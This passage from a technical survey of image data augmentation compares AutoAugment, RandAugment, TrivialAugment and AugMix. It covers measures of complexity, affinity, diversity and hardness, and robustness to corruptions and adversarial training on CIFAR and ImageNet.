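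The RandAugment paper mainly objects that AutoAugment scores policies using small child models and small datasets. The researchers measured the best single magnitude for all operations, using Wide-ResNets of seven widths and training sets of eight sizes, and found that it rose with both. The effect of training set size is surprising, since one would expect scarce data to call for stronger augmentation. The researchers guess that drastic changes obscure the signal when there are few images. A policy found with 4,000 images and a small network would therefore be too mild for 50,000 images and a large one, and improving the controller would not fix that. Results on ImageNet fit this account. RandAugment and AutoAugment both reached 77.6% accuracy on ResNet-50, but on the much larger EfficientNet-B7, RandAugment reached 85.0% and AutoAugment 84.4%.

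TrivialAugment has nothing to tune. For each image, it picks one operation and one of 31 strengths, both uniformly at random, and applies the operation at that strength. *TrivialAugment* (Müller and Hutter, 2021) introduced the method as a baseline and found that it matched or beat the searched policies in almost every classification test. Müller and Hutter also re-ran the published policies of several competing methods in their own code, ten times each, which is fairer than comparing figures from separate papers. The table gives percentage errors for a WRN-28-10.

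| Method | What it tunes | Cost of the CIFAR-10 search | CIFAR-10, as published | CIFAR-10, re-run | CIFAR-100, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 25 sub-policies | 5,000 GPU hours | 2.6 | 2.69 | 17.09 |
| Population Based Augmentation | a schedule | 5 GPU hours | 2.6 | – | – |
| Fast AutoAugment | a large set of sub-policies | 3.5 GPU hours | 2.7 | 2.57 | 16.73 |
| RandAugment | two settings | about 25 GPU hours | 2.7 | 2.88 | 16.90 |
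| TrivialAugment, RandAugment's ranges | nothing | none | 2.5 | 2.54 | 16.46 |
| TrivialAugment, wider ranges | nothing | none | 2.5 | 2.54 | 15.67 |

The hours are only a rough guide because the GPUs differ. RandAugment's figure is based on Müller and Hutter's timings, in which one training run takes about 5.6 hours and trying the five settings takes as long as 4.5 runs. RandAugment is simple, but it can take more GPU time to tune than Fast AutoAugment because it tries its settings on the full-sized network.

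On CIFAR-10 the differences are mostly noise. The 95% interval for AutoAugment is ±0.22 points, wide enough to include TrivialAugment's result. On CIFAR-100 TrivialAugment with wider ranges is clearly ahead, but people chose those ranges, which allow rotations of up to 135 degrees instead of 30. Müller and Hutter therefore also ran TrivialAugment with AutoAugment's operations and ranges. It scored slightly higher than AutoAugment on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, but the intervals overlapped each time.

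### Why random choice did better the second time

These results seem to conflict with the original ablation, in which random policies added nothing to Cutout. The timing of the random draw may explain the difference. Cubuk and colleagues drew a random policy once and kept it throughout training. Müller and Hutter also tested UniformAugment, which applies two random operations to each image, each with probability 0.5 and a random strength. This is almost the same mixture, lacking only SamplePairing, but it is redrawn for every image. Its error was 2.54%, compared with 2.97% for their default augmentation, which includes Cutout, so the different training set-up accounts for only a small part of the gap between the two studies.

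If this is right, much of what the controller learned made up for a limitation of AutoAugment's format, which fixes 25 sub-policies in advance. But the number of different images isn't the full explanation either. When Müller and Hutter restricted TrivialAugment to maximum strength, which leaves one version of each operation apart from its direction, the error barely changed on CIFAR-10 (2.55%) and rose from 16.46% to 17.02% on CIFAR-100.

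*DivAug* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2021) measures variety differently, by how far a network's predicted class probabilities spread out across several augmented versions of one image. It reports that gains in accuracy correlate strongly with this spread. The method makes random versions of each image and trains on a few whose predictions lie far apart. It matched leading search-based methods without a separate search, although it still selects which versions to train on.

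The strongest evidence against searching comes from a direct comparison by Müller and Hutter on a smaller network, WRN-40-2. They tried all 90 combinations of RandAugment's two settings and kept the best. This took 91 training runs and gave an error of 3.58%, while TrivialAugment reached 3.38% with one run. These results concern only clean accuracy, however, and in *RandAugment* Cubuk and colleagues left the method's effect on robustness as an open question.

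### Where a search still helps

Learned choices have outperformed random ones most clearly when training data are scarce. In the RandAugment experiments, a WRN-28-10 trained on 4,000 CIFAR-10 images had an error of 12.3% with AutoAugment and 13.2% with RandAugment. Learning a probability for each operation reduced RandAugment's error to 12.6%. With all 50,000 images, the three methods were within 0.1 percentage points of each other. AutoAugment had also searched for its policy on the small dataset, which gave it an advantage there.

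Random choice works less well on other tasks. Müller and Hutter found that TrivialAugment does not work for object detection without tuning. RandAugment came within 0.3 points of AutoAugment on that task after trying six settings, while AutoAugment's search took about 15,000 GPU hours. However, AutoAugment also had special operations for the boxes around objects.

Search-free methods work because someone has already removed the harmful operations from the set they sample at random. When Müller and Hutter added blurring, smoothing and flips, including a vertical flip, to AutoAugment's operations, TrivialAugment's error on SVHN rose from 1.96% to 2.37%. Cubuk and colleagues had made much the same point in 2018, when they named the search space, rather than the search method, as their main contribution.

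Most newer methods adapt the augmentation while the network trains instead of finding a fixed policy in advance. *Sample-aware RandAugment* (Xiao, Yu and Yu, 2025) collects results for a WRN-28-10 from the original papers, which used similar but not identical training. The best searched method on CIFAR-10, MADAug, has an error of 2.1%, compared with 2.54% for TrivialAugment. MADAug uses a validation set during training to fit the augmentation to individual images, so its lead is weak evidence for AutoAugment's kind of search.

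Xiao and colleagues' own method adapts without searching. It augments half of each batch at random. For the other half, it sets the strength according to the probability the network currently assigns to the correct label, so easy images get stronger changes than hard ones. Its error was 2.33% on CIFAR-10, about halfway between TrivialAugment and MADAug, and 15.36% on CIFAR-100, the lowest in their comparison for that network.

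*Ctrl-A* limits the strength of each operation separately. Every few epochs, it measures how much validation accuracy drops as the operation gets stronger and adjusts the limit accordingly. This takes about as much compute as TrivialAugment. *Ctrl-A* also reports that the usual way of training a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 can hide differences between augmentation methods. A tie in that setting, such as the one between AutoAugment and TrivialAugment, is therefore weaker evidence than ten careful runs would suggest.

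In the latest comparison, Shrestha and colleagues trained for 20 epochs. TrivialAugment reached 80.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48.1% on CIFAR-100, which was 5.0 and 6.3 points higher than AutoAugment. The two were level on SVHN. These results are evidence against AutoAugment's policy in short training, but not against searching in general.

Augmentation programs written by language models did better than either, scoring 88.8%, 58.3% and 95.9% on the three datasets. The best program for CIFAR-100 was one of ten from a code model without fine-tuning, and it beat the best result from a search over 6,000 random combinations of library operations by 8 points. One reason, according to Shrestha and colleagues, is that the programs can contain combinations and settings that a fixed menu rules out. Another is that the top scorer among thousands of candidates tends to be one that a noisy one-epoch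 test has overrated. The researchers did not retrain a small random sample of the 6,000, which would have separated the two explanations. AutoAugment's search could also have selected overrated policies, though its longer tests should have been less misleading.

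## Complexity, diversity and hardness of an augmentation

Two augmentations can give much the same clean accuracy but change images in very different ways, as AutoAugment and TrivialAugment do on CIFAR-10. Robustness researchers therefore also describe an augmentation by its complexity (how much it alters an image's colours and fine detail), its diversity (how varied the results are) and its hardness (how poorly a trained network performs on them). These properties are easy to confuse because drastic augmentations often score high on all three, but an augmentation can score high on one and not on another. Diversity also depends on how it is measured, and AutoAugment is more diverse than the base augmentation by some measures but not by others.

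### Simple and complex augmentations

In *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*, Addepalli, Jain and Babu (2022) call an augmentation simple if it preserves an image's low-level features and complex if it changes them. Low-level features are those visible without recognising any object, such as colours and the content of small patches. The base augmentation is simple, while operations such as Color, Brightness, Solarize and Equalize are complex. AutoAugment's policy as a whole counts as complex, although it also contains shears, rotations and shifts.

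The pixel-by-pixel difference between an image and its augmented version is a poor measure of how much the augmentation changes the image's colours. If the left half of an image is black and the right half is white, flipping it horizontally changes every pixel by 255, the largest possible difference, but the image still contains exactly the same colours. Turning the black into a very dark grey and the white into a very light grey changes each pixel by only about 20, but replaces both of the original colours.

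Addepalli and colleagues use two measures that ignore position. The first is the mean squared error between the two images' colour histograms, which count how often each value occurs in an image. The second matches each 8-by-8-pixel patch of one image to the most similar patch in the other image or its mirror image, then averages the squared errors. A horizontal flip scores zero on both. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of each measure over the CIFAR-10 test images.

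| Compared with the unaugmented image | Histogram error | Patch error |
|---|---|---|
| Base augmentation | 133.60 ± 94.05 | 43.68 ± 23.37 |
| AutoAugment | 289.25 ± 405.11 | 51.39 ± 24.23 |

Since flips cause no errors, the base augmentation's errors must come from padding and cropping. Shifting the image 4 pixels both horizontally and vertically replaces 240 of its 1,024 pixels with black, which changes the histogram even though the rest of the image is intact.

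AutoAugment more than doubles the histogram error but raises the patch error by only 18%, about a third of a standard deviation. On these figures, its complexity is mostly in colour, and one could hardly tell from the patch error of a single image which augmentation had produced it. The standard deviation of AutoAugment's histogram error is well above the mean. Since an error cannot be negative, this implies many small errors and a few very large ones. Addepalli and colleagues attribute this to the policy's mixture of operations, some of which change an image no more than the base augmentation does.

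Addepalli and colleagues also measured the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), a standard distance between two sets of images based on the features a pretrained network extracts from them. The FID from the unaugmented images is 24.02 for the base augmentation and 37.62 for AutoAugment. When an attacker perturbs both sets, the distances rise to 33.41 and 43.75. The researchers use this larger distance between attacked images to explain why complex augmentations have given disappointing results in adversarial training. AutoAugment's images are the furthest away, but the attack adds more distance for the base augmentation (9.4) than for AutoAugment (6.1). This narrows the gap between the two, which does not fit the explanation well.

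### The mix inside the CIFAR-10 policy

The table of sub-policies that Cubuk and colleagues published makes it possible to work out how often the policy does nothing, something mild or something drastic. If a sub-policy's two operations have probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, it leaves an image alone with probability $(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$. The average over all 25 sub-policies is

$$\frac{1}{25}\sum_{i=1}^{25}(1-p_{i,1})(1-p_{i,2}) = \frac{5.58}{25} \approx 0.223$$

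which matches the 0.22 that Addepalli and colleagues report. Averaging $p_1p_2$ in the same way shows that 28% of images receive both operations, which leaves 49% with exactly one. The sub-policies vary a lot around these averages. One that pairs Invert at 0.1 with Contrast at 0.2 leaves 72% of its images untouched, while one that applies Sharpness twice, at 0.8 and 0.9, leaves only 2%.

Of the 25 sub-policies, 18 change only colour or tone (counting contrast and sharpness), 3 change only geometry, and 4 combine one operation of each type. Weighting them by their probabilities gives the share of training images that each kind of change affects:

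| What the policy changes | Share of images |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 22.3% |
| Colour or tone only | 60.0% |
| Geometry only | 13.2% |
| Both | 4.5% |

Some operations change almost nothing even when they are applied. One sub-policy uses Sharpness at level 5, the middle of its range, where the factor is close to 1, and a factor of 1 leaves the image unchanged. AutoContrast has no effect on an image that already runs from black to white. Two sub-policies apply Equalize twice, and the second pass changes little.

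The sub-policy at the other extreme shifts the image vertically at level 9 with probability 0.9, then again with probability 0.7. In Google's code, each shift moves the image 9 pixels up or down at random. Both shifts apply 63% of the time, and in half of those cases they go the same way, which pushes 18 of the 32 rows out of the frame. About 1.3% of all training images lose more than half their content this way.

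Addepalli and colleagues saw the same mixture when they compared each image's features before and after augmentation. With AutoAugment alone, a large share of the images stayed almost identical to the originals, and the rest varied widely in similarity. When they then applied the base augmentation, as they do in training, the results overlapped heavily with those of the base augmentation alone. This overlap is unavoidable because 22% of the images in the "complex" set received only the simple augmentation.

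### Affinity

Histograms and patches describe the images alone, but a network may ignore a large change and stumble over a small one. Affinity measures the change by its effect on a network. Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues (2020), in *Affinity and Diversity*, train a model $m$ on unaugmented data and apply the augmentation $a$ once to each validation image. They then compare the model's accuracy, $\text{Acc}_m$, on the augmented images, $D'_{val}$, with its accuracy on the originals, $D_{val}$:

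$$\text{affinity}(a) = \text{Acc}_m(D'_{val}) - \text{Acc}_m(D_{val})$$

An affinity of zero means that the model is equally accurate on both sets. An affinity of −15 means that its accuracy is 15 percentage points lower on the augmented images, which are well outside what it has learned. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues illustrate affinity with two clusters of points that a classifier must separate. Moving the clusters parallel to the boundary between them doesn't change the affinity, because no point changes sides, but it increases the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how much two distributions differ.

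Affinity is an average over images, so an augmentation applied with probability $p$ has $p$ times the affinity it would have if always applied. In one experiment, Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues rotated images by exactly 60 degrees and raised the probability of rotation from 10% to 90%. Affinity fell linearly, as expected, but test accuracy peaked at an intermediate probability. AutoAugment leaves 22% of images unchanged, so its affinity is closer to zero than it would be if every image were changed.

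Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues plotted AutoAugment's policy on a chart but did not state its affinity in the text. The accuracies that Addepalli and colleagues report give an estimate. Their ResNet-18, trained adversarially with the base augmentation, classified 82.41% of the unaltered test images correctly and 63.79% of those altered by AutoAugment, a difference of −18.6 points. The difference was −18.5 points for WRN-34-10, a much larger network. The estimate might differ for an ordinarily trained network, but it was similar for two networks of very different sizes.

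An augmentation with low affinity can still improve accuracy. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues tested 204 augmentations on CIFAR-10 and found that, among those that helped, affinity predicted accuracy poorly. A 45-degree rotation applied half the time and Cutout both had affinities below −15 but raised test accuracy by more than 2 points over training without augmentation. Affinity was a useful predictor only in combination with diversity. Accuracy consistently rose with affinity among augmentations of equal diversity, and generally rose with diversity among those of equal affinity. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues note that AutoAugment's policies contain both high-affinity and low-affinity transformations.

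### Three measures of diversity

Their main measure of diversity is the final training loss of a model trained with the augmentation:

$$\mathcal{D}[a; m; D_{train}] := \mathbb{E}_{D'_{train}}[L_{train}]$$

The reasoning is that more varied data are harder to fit. The difficulty comes from the variation rather than from the individual images, since an ordinary network can memorise a fixed set of 50,000 images, however odd they look. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues checked this by applying each augmentation to the training set once and then keeping the altered images fixed. The training loss was always lower than with fresh random changes, and it varied little between augmentations. Training on the fixed copies almost always gave lower test accuracy than training on the originals, so the benefit of augmentation depends on showing the network new versions of the images.

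This reasoning is weaker for adversarial training, where networks often cannot fit even the unaugmented images robustly. A high loss could therefore come from either the variety or the difficulty of the augmented images.

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also consider entropy, which needs no network at all. It depends only on how many versions $x'$ of an image $X$ the augmentation can produce, and how likely each one is:

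$$\mathcal{D}_{Ent} = -\mathbb{E}_X\Big[\sum_{x'} p(x'|X)\log p(x'|X)\Big]$$

With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits, and each extra bit means twice as many equally likely versions. The values below are calculated from the formula, using AutoAugment's operations as implemented in Google's code.

| Augmentation | Possible versions of an image | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Flip every image | 1 | 0 |
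| Flip half the time | 2 | 1 |
| Always rotate by 60 degrees, in a random direction | 2 | 1 |
| The same rotation, two-thirds of the time | 3 | 1.58 |
| AutoAugment's sub-policy (Rotate, 0.7, 2), (TranslateX, 0.3, 9) | 9 | 2.76 |
| AutoAugment's whole CIFAR-10 policy | under 100 | under 6.5 |
| Base augmentation | 162 | 7.34 |

The base augmentation has 81 crop positions, each with or without a flip, and all 162 results are equally likely, so by entropy it is more diverse than AutoAugment's entire policy. A one-pixel shift and a photographic negative each count as one more version, which is why entropy can rank a mild augmentation so high. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues themselves doubt that entropies can be compared across different types of transformation. The comparison rarely comes up in practice because people use the two augmentations together, which produces up to about 15,000 versions.

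The variance diversity that Liu and colleagues use in DivAug reverses the ranking. For a set $S$ of augmented versions of one image, the formula is:

$$\mathcal{D}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x^{t_j} \in S}\big[\Delta^\top \Delta\big], \qquad \Delta = \hat{p}(y|x^{t_j}) - \mathbb{E}_{x^{t_j} \in S}\,\hat{p}(y|x^{t_j})$$

Here $\hat{p}(y|x^{t_j})$ is the list of class probabilities that the network assigns to version $j$, and $\Delta$ is its distance from the average list. Suppose a network assigns probability 1 to a single class for each of four versions of a cat image. The diversity is 0 if it predicts "cat" all four times, 0.375 if it predicts "dog" once and "cat" three times, and 0.75 if all four predictions differ.

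The formula comes from expanding the training loss around the average prediction $\psi$. The deviations from an average cancel out, so the first-order term disappears, and the loss becomes approximately

$$l(\psi, y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta^\top l''(\psi, y)\,\Delta\big]$$

where $l''$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Training on augmented images therefore penalises inconsistent predictions, and the penalty grows with their spread. With the usual cross-entropy loss, only the probability of the correct class enters this penalty. Liu and colleagues replace $l''$ with the identity matrix, which counts every class equally and makes labels unnecessary.

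One measure of diversity is the spread over four augmented versions of each CIFAR-10 training image, measured with a WRN-40-2 trained without augmentation. DivAug scored highest, followed by RandAugment, AutoAugment and the default augmentation of cropping, flipping and Cutout. Accuracy broadly followed the same order, except that AutoAugment reached 96.3% on this network and RandAugment 96.1%.

Liu and colleagues' most plausible explanation for AutoAugment's low score is that RandAugment draws on many more combinations of operations. They also suggest that AutoAugment's search is designed to keep augmented images close to the originals and that its policy lacks SamplePairing. Neither reason is convincing, because the search doesn't reward closeness and RandAugment doesn't use SamplePairing either.

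Variance diversity is zero if a network gives the same answer with complete confidence for every version of an image, however many versions there are. To get a score above zero, an augmentation has to be at least slightly difficult for the network, so variance diversity partly measures hardness too.

### Hardness

Hardness is affinity turned upside down and adapted to adversarial training. Li and Spratling (2023), in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, define it as a ratio of robust accuracies:

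$$\text{hardness} = \frac{\text{Robustness}(M, D_{test})}{\text{Robustness}(M, D'_{test})}$$

The hardness of an augmentation is the robustness of a model $M$ on the test set $D_{test}$ divided by its robustness on the augmented test set $D'_{test}$. $M$ is trained adversarially on unaugmented images, and robustness is accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack. A hardness of 1 means the augmented images are as easy to attack as the originals, and a hardness of 2 means the model's robust accuracy on them is half as high. Hardness depends on the model, so the same rotation can be harder for one network than for another.

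Li and Spratling used a narrow network, WRN-34-1, whose robust accuracy on the original images was 46.93%. They applied each operation to every test image and looked for the strengths that lowered this accuracy to 45%, 40% and so on down to 15%. They numbered these steps from 1 to 7. The table shows four of the steps for four operations.

| Level | Robust accuracy | Hardness | Rotate | TranslateX | Color factor | Side of Cutout square |
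|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 1.04 | 3° | 1 pixel | 0.7 | 3 pixels |
| 3 | 35% | 1.34 | 12° | 4 pixels | 0.1 | 9 pixels |
| 5 | 25% | 1.87 | 19° | 7 pixels | – | 13 pixels |
| 7 | 15% | 3.12 | 31° | 11 pixels | – | 18 pixels |

An augmentation's complexity differs from its hardness. A Color factor of 0.1 turns a photograph nearly grey, which is a complex change, but it is only about as hard as a sideways shift of 4 pixels, which the base augmentation can produce. Larger shifts are much harder but no more complex in colour.

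AutoAugment's operations are spread across this scale. Its 6-degree rotation is just below level 2, its removal of nearly all colour (in Google's code) is at level 3, and its 9-pixel shifts are at level 6. The 14-pixel shifts in PyTorch's version are above the top of the scale.

Li and Spratling ranked the hardness of the whole policy without measuring it. They placed it second of five augmentations, below TrivialAugment and above two strengths of Cutout and the base augmentation, reasoning that it stacks more and stronger changes. The results of Addepalli and colleagues again allow an estimate. Robust accuracy fell from 50.00% on unaltered images to 37.07% on AutoAugment's images for the ResNet-18, and from 55.58% to 40.83% for the WRN-34-10. The ratios are 1.35 and 1.36, close to level 3. The comparison is approximate because Addepalli and colleagues used a different attack and had trained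 both networks with the base augmentation, but it suggests that, on average, AutoAugment's images are about as hard as ordinary images rotated by 12 degrees.

Li and Spratling themselves point out a flaw in the measure. Training with Color or with either direction of Translate at level 3 gave no better results than training without augmentation, although other operations at the same level helped. The images these operations produce are easier to attack, but apparently not harder to learn. Translate probably doesn't help because CIFAR-10 objects are mostly in the middle of the picture, so a longer shift mainly widens a black strip at the edge. For Color, Li and Spratling suspect a loss of variety, since every image comes out grey.

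Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that, in ordinary training, augmentations with higher affinity, and therefore less hardness, are better at a given level of diversity. This is closer to Li and Spratling's finding that too much hardness harms adversarial training than Li and Spratling suggest. They contrast the two studies by saying that Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues recommend making augmentations both more diverse and harder.

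### Diversity without hardness, and hardness without diversity

An augmentation can be hard without being diverse. If a program turns every image upside down, the images are very hard for a network trained on upright ones, but there is only one version of each, so the entropy is zero. In the experiments of Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues, training this way throughout cut test accuracy by almost 50 points. When they stopped flipping after the first third of training, accuracy ended up higher than without augmentation. The upright images were then new to the network, so the change added some of the variety that the augmentation lacked. Flipping every image left to right behaved similarly, and when it was switched off at the right moment, it did better than the usual flip with 50% probability.

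Small random crops, by contrast, are diverse but easy, since there are dozens of them and a network copes well with each. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) show a similar contrast with stronger methods in *AugMax*. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with only flips and small shifts, then plotted the features it extracted from images of three classes. The unaltered images formed three separate clusters. AugMix, which blends several randomly altered copies of an image, widened each cluster but put very few images near the boundaries between classes. Images attacked with PGD gathered in a small region around those boundaries. The AugMix images were therefore diverse but not hard, and the attacked images were the reverse, although a plot of three classes only illustrates this difference and does not measure it.

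Li and Spratling went further and varied diversity while holding hardness fixed. They have no single formula for diversity, and instead vary it in three ways:

- **Spatial diversity** is the number of places where a change can occur. A 4-by-4 Cutout square fits into a CIFAR-10 image in about 800 positions, whereas a rotation of a given strength has only two versions, one in each direction. Li and Spratling compared ordinary Cutout with a variant that always blanks the same square, chosen once before training.
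- **Type diversity** is the number of different operations. They drew one operation per image from a pool of up to ten, all with roughly the same hardness.
- **Strength diversity** is the range of strengths. They used level 4 alone, then levels 3 to 5, 2 to 6 and 1 to 7. Because the levels are evenly spaced in robust accuracy, the average stays at 30% each time.

In adversarial training, varying the position of the Cutout square reduced robust overfitting and improved both clean and robust accuracy at nearly every level of hardness. Larger pools of operations had the same effect, most clearly at the higher levels of hardness. A wider range of strengths raised clean accuracy for almost every operation, but it clearly improved robust accuracy for only three: Rotate and the fixed-position versions of Cutout and of a cropping operation. Greater hardness improved robust accuracy only up to a point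 that depended on the network, and it usually reduced clean accuracy. *AROID* (2023), which learns augmentations during adversarial training, is therefore designed for high diversity but only moderate hardness.

The same operation can be harmful alone and useful in a mixture. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024) tested this on a version of CIFAR-10 with very unequal class sizes, by restricting RandAugment to one operation at a time. Only Contrast improved robust accuracy, and Solarize, AutoContrast and Equalize clearly lowered it. Yet including those three in the full pool still helped. They also fill 20 of the 50 places in AutoAugment's CIFAR-10 policy, so testing its operations one by one would be a poor way to judge the policy. *Rethinking data augmentation for adversarial robustness* (2023) compared five augmentation methods at increasing probabilities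 and found that the probability of applying them also significantly affected robustness, contrary to some earlier work.

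## AutoAugment and robustness to image corruptions

AutoAugment's search rewarded only accuracy on clean images, but networks trained with its policies also do better on noisy, blurred and foggy ones. The size of the gain depends on which corruptions are tested and how closely they resemble the operations in the policy.

### Scoring a classifier on corrupted images

CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C are the corrupted versions of the two datasets' test images. On CIFAR-10-C, researchers usually average the error rate over all 15 corruptions and five severities. On ImageNet-C they mostly report the mean corruption error (mCE), which allows for some corruptions being harder than others. For each corruption $c$, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a classifier's error rates $E_{s,c}$ over the severities $s$ and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an early deep network:

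$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mCE is the average of the 15 ratios, expressed as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower scores are better. A ResNet-50 scored 76.7, but much of the improvement came from its higher accuracy on clean images. When Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted each network's clean error before computing the ratios, robustness appeared to decline from AlexNet to ResNet.

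Scores from different studies are hard to compare. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) reports an mCE of 80.6 for a ResNet-50 with the same clean error, 23.9%. The gap of about 4 points between studies is half the improvement that *AugMix* reports for AutoAugment.

### AutoAugment, noise and adversarial training compared

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 in four ways: with the base augmentation alone, with added Gaussian noise, with adversarial training, and with AutoAugment. They removed the sub-policies containing Brightness and Contrast because the test includes both changes. The table gives accuracies in percent, except for the last row, which gives the mCE relative to the ordinary network instead of AlexNet.

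| Test images | Ordinary | Gaussian noise | Adversarial | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 96.9 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3 | 82.9 | 81.0 | 86.1 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 78.3 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 83.1 | 68.8 | 85.6 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 76.2 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 89.8 | 85.3 | 70.7 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 94.6 |
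| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 95.3 |
| mCE | 100 | 98 | 108 | 64 |

AutoAugment had the best average and improved on the ordinary network for every corruption except pixelation. Accuracy rose by 8.8 points on corrupted images but only 0.7 on clean ones, so the policy did more than improve the classifier in general. The gain on corrupted images was uneven, with impulse noise (scattered pixels of extreme colour) and glass blur accounting for almost 40% of it.

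Adversarial training raised average accuracy but made the mCE worse, because the mCE averages ratios of error rates. On brightened images, the ordinary network had an error of 5.1% and the adversarially trained one 13.0%. This 8-point difference enters the mCE as a ratio of 2.6.

Yin and colleagues found a similar but smaller benefit on ImageNet, where they could test 12 of the 15 corruptions. A ResNet-50 averaged 50.9% accuracy with ordinary training, 57.4% when trained with Gaussian noise and 58.8% when trained with AutoAugment. This time AutoAugment did worse than ordinary training only on zoom blur, and pixelation was among the corruptions it helped with most.

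### Errors by spatial frequency

Training with noise improves accuracy on images corrupted by noise and blur but reduces it on images with fog or altered contrast. Yin and colleagues explain this by spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of waves of light and dark. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and gradual shading, and high frequencies carry edges and fine texture. Natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies. Random noise spreads its energy evenly across frequencies, so it has far more high-frequency content than a photograph, while fog and lower contrast mainly alter the low frequencies.

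Networks can classify images using either low-frequency or high-frequency information. Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on ImageNet images with one or the other filtered out. Accuracy was above 30% when only low-frequency blobs of colour remained, and above 50% when only high-frequency detail that a person can barely see remained. A network that relies on such detail will fail when noise obscures it.

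To find where a network is vulnerable, they added one wave at a time to the test images:

$$\tilde{X}_{i,j} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

Here $U_{i,j}$ is a wave of a single frequency and direction, $v$ is its strength, and $r$ is randomly $+1$ or $-1$. The error rates for all the waves form a heat map. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Training with Gaussian noise and adversarial training both made networks much more robust at high frequencies but less robust at the lowest ones. When noise was confined to the very lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as either the noise-trained or the adversarially trained network.

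On ImageNet, AutoAugment's heat map had the largest area of low error around the low and middle frequencies. Yin and colleagues attribute its broad benefit to the variety of its operations, which do not bias the network towards only low or only high frequencies. But they found that AutoAugment made the network less robust than ordinary training did at some frequencies. They concluded that benchmarks need to change over time and that researchers should check whether their own methods cause new weaknesses.

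Frequency only partly explains robustness to corruptions. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on artificial noise with the same frequency content as fog, it became more robust to low-frequency waves, as expected, but its accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. Frequency better explains robustness to high-frequency corruptions, perhaps because a network can learn to ignore fine detail but needs broad shapes.

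### Practice on the test

The main objection to these results is that AutoAugment's operations resemble the test corruptions. If a network trains on images with altered contrast, its score on the contrast corruption is weak evidence of robustness to corruptions absent from training. Removing Brightness and Contrast from the policy only partly addresses this, because Equalize and AutoContrast also change contrast and fill 16 of the 50 operation slots in the published CIFAR-10 policy. Yin and colleagues kept Equalize and AutoContrast, and accuracy on the contrast corruption rose by 13 points.

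An operation can also resemble a corruption without sharing its name. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, point out that Solarize and impulse noise both put bright pixels into an image. The AutoAugment policy that Yin and colleagues tested still included Solarize, and its largest gain in their table was on impulse noise.

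To measure such resemblance, Mintun and colleagues describe each transform $t$ by the average change it causes in the last hidden layer of a network trained with only the default augmentation. They write this change as $f(t)$. The distance from an augmentation method to a corruption is then the distance from the corruption's average to the closest of many random samples $\mathbb{A}$ of the augmentation:

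$$d_{\text{MSD}} = \min_{a \in \mathbb{A}} \big\| f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)] \big\|$$

They use the closest sample because a network needs only a few relevant examples to learn to handle a corruption. When they trained a network on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, its error on impulse noise stayed low unless almost none of the training images contained that noise. An operation that a policy applies only occasionally can therefore make a network more robust to a similar corruption.

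Mintun and colleagues trained networks with 512 combinations of nine operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between the augmentation's distance to the corruption and the network's error on it was above 0.6. AutoAugment broadly fitted this pattern. It was close to the contrast and defocus blur corruptions and did well on them, but its distance to fog did not predict its error there.

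### AugMix

Hendrycks and colleagues designed AugMix for corruption robustness and were stricter about avoiding overlap between training augmentations and test corruptions. They started from AutoAugment's operations, dropped Contrast, Color, Brightness, Sharpness and Cutout, and used no noise or blur.

AugMix has no learned policy. For each image $x$, the program builds three chains, each of one to three randomly chosen operations, and applies every chain to its own copy of the image. It then averages the three results with random weights $w_i$ that sum to 1, and blends the average with the original using another random weight $m$:

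$$x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x)$$

A long chain of operations can leave an image unrecognisable. Blending several short chains gives variety while keeping the original visible.

The second part of AugMix is a loss that penalises disagreement. The program makes two AugMix copies of each image, and the network predicts class probabilities for the original ($p$) and the copies ($p_1$ and $p_2$). With $M$ as the average of the three predictions, the training loss is

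$$L(p, y) + \frac{\lambda}{3}\Big(\text{KL}[p\,\|\,M] + \text{KL}[p_1\,\|\,M] + \text{KL}[p_2\,\|\,M]\Big)$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The bracketed sum divided by 3 is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is zero if the network gives the same answer for all three images, and about 0.64 if the network is certain of "cat" for two of them and of "dog" for the third. The correct label enters only through the original image.

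For comparison, Hendrycks and colleagues also removed the overlapping operations from AutoAugment. The CIFAR columns below give error rates in percent, averaged over four architectures, and the last column gives the mCE of a ResNet-50.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 29.0 | 55.6 | 80.6 |
| AutoAugment without overlap | 26.0 | 52.5 | 72.7 |
| MixUp | 23.5 | 52.6 | – |
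| AugMix | 12.5 | 38.3 | 68.4 |

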